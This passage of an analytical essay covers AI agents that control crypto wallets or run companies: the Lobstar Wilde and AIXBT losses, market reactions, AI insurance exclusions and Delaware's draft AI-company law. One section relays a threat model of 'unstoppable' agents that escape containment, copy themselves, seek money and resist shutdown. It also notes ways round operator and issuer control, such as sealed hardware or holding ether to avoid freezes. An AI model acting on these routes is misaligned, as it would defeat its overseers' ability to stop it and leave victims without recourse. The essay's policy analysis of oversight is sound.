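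The effect of losses also depends on whether ventures fail separately or together. Suppose each unsupervised venture has a 15% chance per quarter of losing 60% of its capital and otherwise grows as before. Relative to supervised ventures, a typical one then shrinks by 2.4% a quarter. But if the accidents are independent, the group's total capital still rises by 1.9% a quarter, because the ventures that avoid accidents grow enough to outweigh the losses. If all the ventures fail at the same moment, the total shrinks at the same rate as the typical venture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, which makes shared disasters more likely. Such disasters would hurt more people at once but would also move capital back to supervised agents more reliably.

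The example leaves out thefts by the operators of supervised ventures, which would move the shares the other way.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet on 20 February 2026. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, the wallet held $50,000 in SOL, which the agent was tasked with turning into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin, LOBSTAR, named the agent's wallet as the recipient of its trading fees, and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

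Two days later an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's record of its holdings.

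Either way, nothing checked the mistaken payment before it went through. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that an agent that signs transactions without approval for each one can take valid but harmful actions even when nobody is attacking it. It also describes a remedy in which the agent holds only one share of a signing key and independent devices or security services hold the others. A service that refused to co-sign very large transfers would have stopped this payment.

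Reports value the lost tokens at about $250,000 or at $441,788. The recipient sold them for a little over $40,000, according to the crypto news site HodlFM, which is between 9% and 16% of their reported value. Pash had not paid for the tokens, which were a gift. The traders who bought them supplied the $40,000, and anyone who sold LOBSTAR during the slump also lost out.

HodlFM reports that LOBSTAR's market capitalization fell to around $600,000 and quickly recovered to more than $8 million. Its capitalization before the accident is less clear. If a 5% holding was worth $250,000, the capitalization was about $5 million, and the token gained at least 60%. If the holding was worth $441,788, the capitalization was about $8.8 million, and the token roughly recovered. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) reports a rise of 190% and links it to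 the story going viral.

The accident may even have helped the agent's finances, since its wallet received fees from the extra trading. At 0.3%, the rate pump.fun pays creators, about $13 million of trading would bring in as much as the recipient got for the tokens. The agent kept handing out smaller token rewards afterwards, and the coverage mentions no new spending limit.

### AIXBT

AIXBT is an agent on Virtuals Protocol that comments on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 an intruder got into its control dashboard and made it send away 55.5 ether. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) put the loss at around $100,000, and the AI Incident Database put it at $106,200. Ether is easy to sell, so the thief could probably get nearly that much for it.

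Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's account described being baited into the payment, while the maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorized access. If the maintainer was right, the thief got in through a tool that people used to control the agent, so a human check was the weak point, as it was when someone took over Ayrey's X account. Whichever explanation is right, a limit on transfers would have reduced the loss.

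The team paused the dashboard, changed servers, moved to new keys and reported the thief's wallet, according to *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack* (Poddar, 2025). These steps make it harder for outsiders to get in, but none limits what the agent can pay out.

The stolen money came from the agent's own wallet, but token holders also lost value because the token's price fell. Poddar reports a fall of 6%, while The Block reports one of more than 21%, to about $0.094. If there were about a billion AIXBT tokens, the usual number on Virtuals, the larger fall cut market capitalization by roughly $25 million, or 250 times the amount stolen.

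| | Lobstar Wilde | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on paper | $250,000 or $441,788 | $100,000 to $106,200 |
| Amount realized | Just over $40,000 | Probably almost all of it |
| Missing check | Approval or a limit for large transfers | A limit on transfers |
| Who bore the loss | Traders who bought the tokens or sold in the slump | The agent's operators, and holders through the price |
| Changes afterwards | No new controls mentioned | New servers and keys |
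| Token before | $5 million to $8.8 million in total | About $0.12 each |
| Token after | $0.6 million, then over $8 million | About $0.094 each |

### Whether buyers punished the failures

AIXBT's buyers seem to have punished the failure, at least for a day. The token lost far more market value than the stolen ether was worth, so they cannot have been reacting only to that loss. Some may have feared more thefts, and others may have been disappointed to learn that people steered a supposedly autonomous agent from a dashboard. Buyers learned of the security failure and the human control at the same time, so the price cannot show which one bothered them.

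Lobstar Wilde's buyers either ignored the failure or bought because of it. An absurd accident is good publicity for a memecoin, and the agent had no customers to disappoint. Investors would be very unlikely to respond this way to a trading fund that lost its clients' money in the same manner.

In the well-known cases, the amount of damage does not predict how strongly the market reacts. GOAT lost about half its value over a spelling mistake that cost nobody anything, AIXBT lost between 6% and 21% after a real theft, and LOBSTAR recovered within about a day after accidentally giving away 5% of its supply.

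Two failures are far too few to show how buyers in general respond. Even if 80% of such accidents lowered a token's price for good, exactly one of two cases would show a lasting fall about a third of the time. Ordinary volatility could also explain much of the movement. If a token's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 15%, as in the earlier calculation, a fall of at least 21% should happen by chance on about one day in twelve. LOBSTAR was also only days old, and the price of a memecoin that new can multiply or collapse for no particular reason.

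Published cases probably exaggerate how often publicity supports a token's price after a mistake. Journalists write about accidents that are funny or large, and they would rarely cover a token that lost its buyers after a dull one.

A price fall also doesn't show that capital moved to supervised agents. People who sold AIXBT may have bought another unsupervised agent's token. The ledger records each wallet's later transactions, so researchers could follow the wallets that sold on the day of an accident, compare their purchases over the next month with those of similar wallets that had not held the token, and check whether the agents whose tokens they bought had spending limits. They could also count how many new founders added such limits, since in Alchian's account, only arrangements that somebody has tried can survive.

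### Harm to people who hold no tokens

Buyers may pay less for a token when its agent loses holders' money, but they have little reason to do so when the agent harms anyone else, and fraud may even raise the price. If an agent defrauds strangers of $100,000 and nobody recovers the money, its treasury grows, and a buyer who looks only at the treasury should pay more for the token. The fraud also passes Alchian's test, which is whether a firm made a profit.

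Buyers might still mind if they expected a lawsuit or a scandal. But either one requires someone to connect the harm to the agent, and the agent to a person. *Crypto x AI* points out that reputation works only after the damage is done, that blockchain payments are final, and that an anonymous operator suffers little from an agent's bad reputation. Such an operator could launch another agent under a new name.

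The survey, which researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) published in June 2026 and revised in August, also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents". Nobody can shut these agents down, and they may hold crypto wallets and social media accounts. Someone could release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape its containment and copy itself. Even an agent with a harmless goal might seek money and try to stay running, because both are useful for almost any goal. The researchers present this as a danger to study and call for work on which threats are realistic. They cite tests in which earlier models copied themselves on a single machine but could not complete every step of spreading to outside servers, partly because of identity checks.

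Some of the technology for removing an agent from its operator's control is already on sale. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run "trustless" agents in sealed hardware. As with TEE_HEE, whoever supplies the machines may still be able to switch such an agent off.

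Investors would have little influence over an unstoppable agent that could pay its own bills. They could sell its token, but a lower price would not slow the agent down because it would no longer need their money. Friedman's argument would still apply in one respect, because an agent that lost money would eventually be unable to pay for computing power. The agents left running would be those best at making money, by whatever means.

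*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* therefore proposes building protections into the infrastructure that agents use. It suggests spending caps and circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent if its spending suddenly speeds up. Legal enforcement is harder because US financial rules mostly apply where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, and an agent that pays other agents directly from its own wallet may never make such an exchange.

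Token issuers remain a check on some agents. Most payments through new systems for AI agents use dollar-linked tokens. According to the survey, Circle and Tether, which issue the main ones, can freeze these tokens and have done so when authorities asked them to enforce sanctions. A founder can't remove that power from an agent that holds USDC. The issuers can't freeze ether, however, so an agent that keeps its savings in ether avoids this check.

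## What venture investors, insurers and company law ask of AI-run firms

Venture capital firms, lenders and insurers can set conditions that buyers of agent tokens rarely can, because they sign contracts with a named company and can withhold their money until it agrees. A venture investor in an ordinary start-up usually asks for a board seat, regular financial statements and a veto over major steps such as selling the company. These rights restrain founders more than agents, because a director who can veto a merger cannot stop an agent's payment unless the company has built that power into the agent's wallet.

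### What the businesses advertise and what their owners keep

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, launched Steve-001 in November 2026, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses Skyfall has bought. The company calls it an "autonomous business harness", but a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

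The early results, which Skyfall supplied itself, are mixed. One business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. These figures do not include the cost of running the agents. A person also approved the main decisions, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the agents produced. In July, Skyfall had planned to spend up to $1 million on one small business and double its revenue within six months. Only one of the three has doubled its revenue so far.

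Skyfall mainly wants to spend less on the people who do the work. It looked for software firms run by their owners or a handful of staff, and planned to give any workers a "generous departure package". It kept the person who approves large decisions. That fits agency theory, since an owner who has bought a whole business bears the full loss from a bad decision, but Skyfall's choice does not show what outside investors would demand. Its founders also had their own reason for caution, because human players did several times better than the leading AI agents in a theme park simulator they had built.

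An owner who approves only major decisions might never review some changes that affect how the agents handle all later work. In one incident, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing each other the same task during a website update, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the necessary access. The network then changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

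Cofounder 3, another product, is sold as a way to run fully autonomous companies. The slogan doesn't specify who controls the bank account, who can change the agents' instructions or who is responsible for a bad contract. Unlike an anonymous token buyer, a venture investor can ask for the list of account signatories and watch someone stop the agents. The investor has to insist on seeing both, since Nate's backers only asked and allegedly got a false answer.

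Some AI-run businesses do not seek investors' approval. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage, so it provides little evidence of what investors want.

### Autonomy scores without prices

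PitchBook sells data and research to investors. In July 2026, its analyst Yang rated 40 commercial agent products in *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), scoring each from 1 to 5 on autonomy and on scope, meaning how much of a job the agent completes.

| Autonomy score | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts only when prompted | Start every action |
| 2 | Uses tools within a single session | Start each session and limit permissions |
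| 3 | Pursues goals with several steps | Approve high-impact actions |
| 4 | Runs for long periods within set limits | Monitor and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Starts transactions under broad authority and keeps its own identity and memory | Set the goals and rules |

The products averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 3.5 for scope, so a typical agent sold to businesses still needs a person's approval for important actions. Yang scored the products as customers use them, rather than by what the agents could do with full permissions. He relied on public documentation, demonstrations and customer case studies. Vendors produce much of this material to win sales, so the true scores may be lower.

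Yang concludes that agents are "not yet priced as economic actors" because their autonomy is still limited. Yang did not compare any product's score with what investors had paid for the company behind it, so this is better read as a forecast that agents will become more valuable as they become more independent than as a finding about valuations. PitchBook's analysts have some reason to be optimistic about new markets, because their clients are looking for markets to invest in.

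Yang gives three reasons for the middling scores. Companies lack the systems to grant agents broad access safely, they worry about authorization and liability, and agents have no easy way to pay for things. Only the worry about liability is clearly a demand for oversight. In Yang's example, an agent finds a seller of data and tests a sample but cannot buy the full dataset, because a person has to open an account and pay. The seller's website requires this step because it was built for people, and the step isn't meant to catch the agent's mistakes. Removing it would save time and might reduce safety only slightly if a spending limit replaced it. Yang expects agents to work within such limits, so even an agent that scored 5 could have human checks.

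To find out whether investors pay for autonomy, researchers could compare the scores with valuations from funding rounds, after accounting for revenue, growth and the date of each round. A study of forty products would be too small to detect a modest effect. It would have an 80% chance of finding a correlation only if the correlation were about 0.43 or stronger (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of the products also belong to companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose valuations depend on many other things.

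*Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, an opinion article from the business school IMD, argues that stock markets reward layoffs and that a company with no employees would be "Wall Street's dream come true". If so, investors are rewarding lower wage bills, which a company can achieve while a few people keep the power to stop its agents. Investors evidently also fund tools that keep AI within the rules. Norm Ai, which sells AI tools for legal compliance, reached a valuation of $1.2 billion in June 2026, according to the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney. Neither example shows whether investors would pay more for an AI-run business because someone supervises it.

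### How insurers can make oversight pay

An insurer that has to pay for an AI agent's accidents has good reason to ask who can stop the agent. The insurer can then refuse to cover AI losses, base the premium on the firm's controls, or pay claims only if those controls were in place.

In the earlier example, a firm has $30,000, and a $5,000 reviewer cuts its yearly chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. Suppose an insurer charges the expected loss plus 25% for its own costs.

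| Insurance | Yearly cost without the reviewer | Yearly cost with the reviewer, before salary | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price depends on controls | $12,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Same price for every firm | $12,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| AI losses excluded | $3,000 | $600 | $2,400 |

The last row gives only the firm's own expected losses, since it can lose no more than its $30,000. Hiring the reviewer is worthwhile only if the insurer can see that the firm has one and lowers the price. But this firm would do even better with neither insurance nor a reviewer, at an expected cost of $3,000 a year instead of $7,500. It therefore has a financial reason to buy insurance only if someone else requires it, such as a large customer, a lender or the law.

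If a company could pay for the whole accident and its insurance excluded AI losses, hiring the reviewer would be worth the salary. Such exclusions can therefore encourage oversight at firms with a lot to lose, but they leave the incentives of thinly funded firms as weak as before.

Insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Berkley's wording applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. A clause that broad applies however closely a human supervises the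 agent, so it gives the policyholder no discount for adding a human check.

Other insurers sell cover that depends on an assessment. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It assesses an AI tool first, and the policy can pay out if the tool later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, ties cover for agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Such terms reward reliable agents and good controls, but not necessarily human checks, because a firm might satisfy an auditor with automatic spending limits and thorough testing.

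An insurer also needs a policyholder it can name, inspect and sue for lying on the application, and an anonymous operator can hardly meet those requirements. Insurance could therefore improve supervision among companies that deal with large customers but have almost no effect on agents that raise money from token buyers.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are registered in Delaware. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described a subcommittee that was drafting a test scheme for AI agents in corporate governance. The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June. It would create a type of company that an AI agent manages, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC).

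Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, who appoints the agent. In principle, the member could be a person or a Delaware company, but only organizations could apply to the test scheme. One AIC could not own another, so founders could not build a chain of companies with no ordinary owner at the end.

The member could not simply take over as manager. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run it temporarily and appoint a new agent within 30 days, and a court could dissolve an AIC that went without one for longer. The form is thus reserved for businesses run by AI, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member would still keep considerable power:

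| Human check | Under the Delaware draft |
|---|---|
| Approving posts | Not required |
| Signing transactions | Not required, but the agent must keep a signed record of every action |
| Spending limits | None on ordinary payments; payouts to the member must leave enough capital in the company |
| Choosing the model and plugins | The member can change the agent's structure, abilities and training |
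| Power to pause | The applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent; the state can suspend the test |
| Votes by token holders | None, because there is only one member |

The member could also dissolve the company at any time. The June draft lets only the member start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

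A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide who could take part. Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how they would stop an agent that exceeded its authority, and plan for winding down the business. The scheme would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved, for example if its activities harmed Delaware residents.

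Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to name its member, state that Delaware did not endorse it, and explain where to complain. The draft's definitions also exclude individuals, so an AIC could apparently trade only with organizations. But a stranger harmed by the agent would get no warning, because they would not be a trading partner.

This structure would suit venture investors better than token buyers. The member can transfer its interest only whole, and only to one new member, so an AIC could not sell small shares of itself to thousands of people. Investors would instead buy shares in the company that owned it. If that owner were a Delaware corporation, it would have a human board, because the state requires directors to be natural persons. A limited liability company (LLC) would not need one, and anonymous backers might still be able to fund it.

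### Who would pay for an agent's mistakes

Like the owner of an ordinary company, the member would normally not be liable for the AIC's debts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that this protection would be the incentive to join the scheme.

The AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized" to keep the full shield. It would have to be able to pay its debts, have enough capital for its line of business and own assets that exceeded its liabilities by a minimum amount. It would also have to hold at least that amount in cash or safe short-term securities, so its own tokens would not count. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

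That minimum could determine whether owners gain financially from human checks. The $5,000 reviewer in the earlier example cuts the chance of an accident by eight percentage points, so owners gain from hiring one only if they have more than $62,500 at stake ($5,000 divided by 0.08). A reviewer would be a good investment if the minimum were $100,000, but if it were $10,000, the owner of a company that held little more than that would do better without one.

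It is also unclear how much the member could lose. One provision protects members from the company's debts, while another makes them add money whenever the company falls short of its capital requirement and lets creditors enforce that duty. If an AIC had $110,000 and a $100,000 minimum, and its agent caused $500,000 of harm, it would need more than $600,000 in assets to meet the requirement. A court could make the member pay about $490,000 if it enforced the duty literally, but might make the member pay nothing if it gave priority to the protection from debts. If the member were itself a company with few assets, victims could collect little either way. Applicants would have to prove they had enough capital, which would reduce this risk at the start of a test.

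Members would lose their protection if they used the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or if they allowed business that they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The second rule gives members a reason to watch their agent, but they would have less reason to watch for misconduct within that purpose. If the agent of a properly funded AIC defrauded a supplier on its own initiative, the supplier could sue the company, and the draft presumes that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. But the member might owe nothing, because the member had not used the company to commit the fraud.

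Other laws could still hold members responsible for their own conduct, such as carelessly changing an agent's instructions. An owner who intervened often might create more grounds for a lawsuit than one who left the agent alone, much as voting can expose DAO members to partnership liability. But a court might also decide that leaving a known fault alone was careless, so it is hard to predict whether these laws would encourage or discourage supervision.

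The draft would let an AIC buy insurance for its member's liability but would not require it to insure against harm to outsiders. The state would rely on capital instead.

### Delaware's reasons and the objections

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies would fail. They expect that if the United States offers these companies no legal home, the activity will move abroad and "onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". An AIC would give victims a named company to sue and a pool of money to collect from. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, made a similar argument at a meeting in June, saying that agents already trade while nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

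The draft is a reasonable answer to the problem of anonymous capital, but only for founders who volunteer. Someone who wants to avoid its requirements for capital, logs and a named owner can still launch a token. Kevin Werbach's paper *Agents, Inc* lists what must be in place before the law can deal with agents, including an identifiable responsible party, a way to trace causes, and available funds. The draft has rules for all three, but they would not apply to the agents that are hardest to trace.

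Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would add to this. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme, and Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, calls this overlap the plan's catch.

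James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the state's plan for AI-run companies. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer fears the plan could protect owners and investors from liability for an AI's harmful actions. He asked about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has also called the liability shield too generous and said the state had not justified it well enough.

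Comer's committee complained of a "lack of transparency" in the title of its announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. Under the draft, records that participants gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators and grand juries, but generally not with the public. The committee could publish interim results and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

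Some secrecy is understandable, since applicants would hand over business plans and security details. But it would also keep investors from learning which agents had caused accidents or needed a person to step in, so they could not charge more for funding the riskier ones. Each test is meant to show how AI-run companies behave, but market participants would learn little from it until it was over. The state could reduce this problem by publishing anonymous accident reports during the tests.

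According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft proposal in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. Legislators are likely to consider it in 2027. The governor's office has said it is reviewing Comer's letter.

### Whether limited liability would depend on human checks

Founders can already form an LLC and let an agent do most of the work. Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. An AIC would make the agent's authority and the owner's protection more certain than an LLC does, but the founder would have to meet a capital requirement, keep detailed records, name an owner and ensure the agent can be shut down.

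The bill would therefore make it legally easier to remove a manager who makes everyday decisions, but it would require some emergency powers of companies that take part. In the founder's inequality, greater legal certainty increases the gain from removing the manager, and the capital requirement raises θ, the share of losses that buyers count. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the minimum capital. The bill would not require anyone to approve a large payment before it went out, so an agent could lose everything the company owned before the owner or the state stopped it.

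Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 that relies more on people. It would allow companies that AI agents could run without any shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous type would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability would give the promoter a strong reason to set up the company carefully, but the reason may be weaker if the liability does not cover what the agent does later.

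In Delaware, the most important safeguard, the duty to be able to terminate the agent, could disappear after the test. The draft puts that duty in a chapter on the test scheme, along with the warnings to trading partners and the Secretary of State's power of immediate suspension. The AI manager, the capital requirement and the liability shield are in a separate chapter on company law, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make permanent if the tests go well. Unless legislators copied the safeguards across, an AIC could then keep its limited liability without proving that anyone could switch its agent off.
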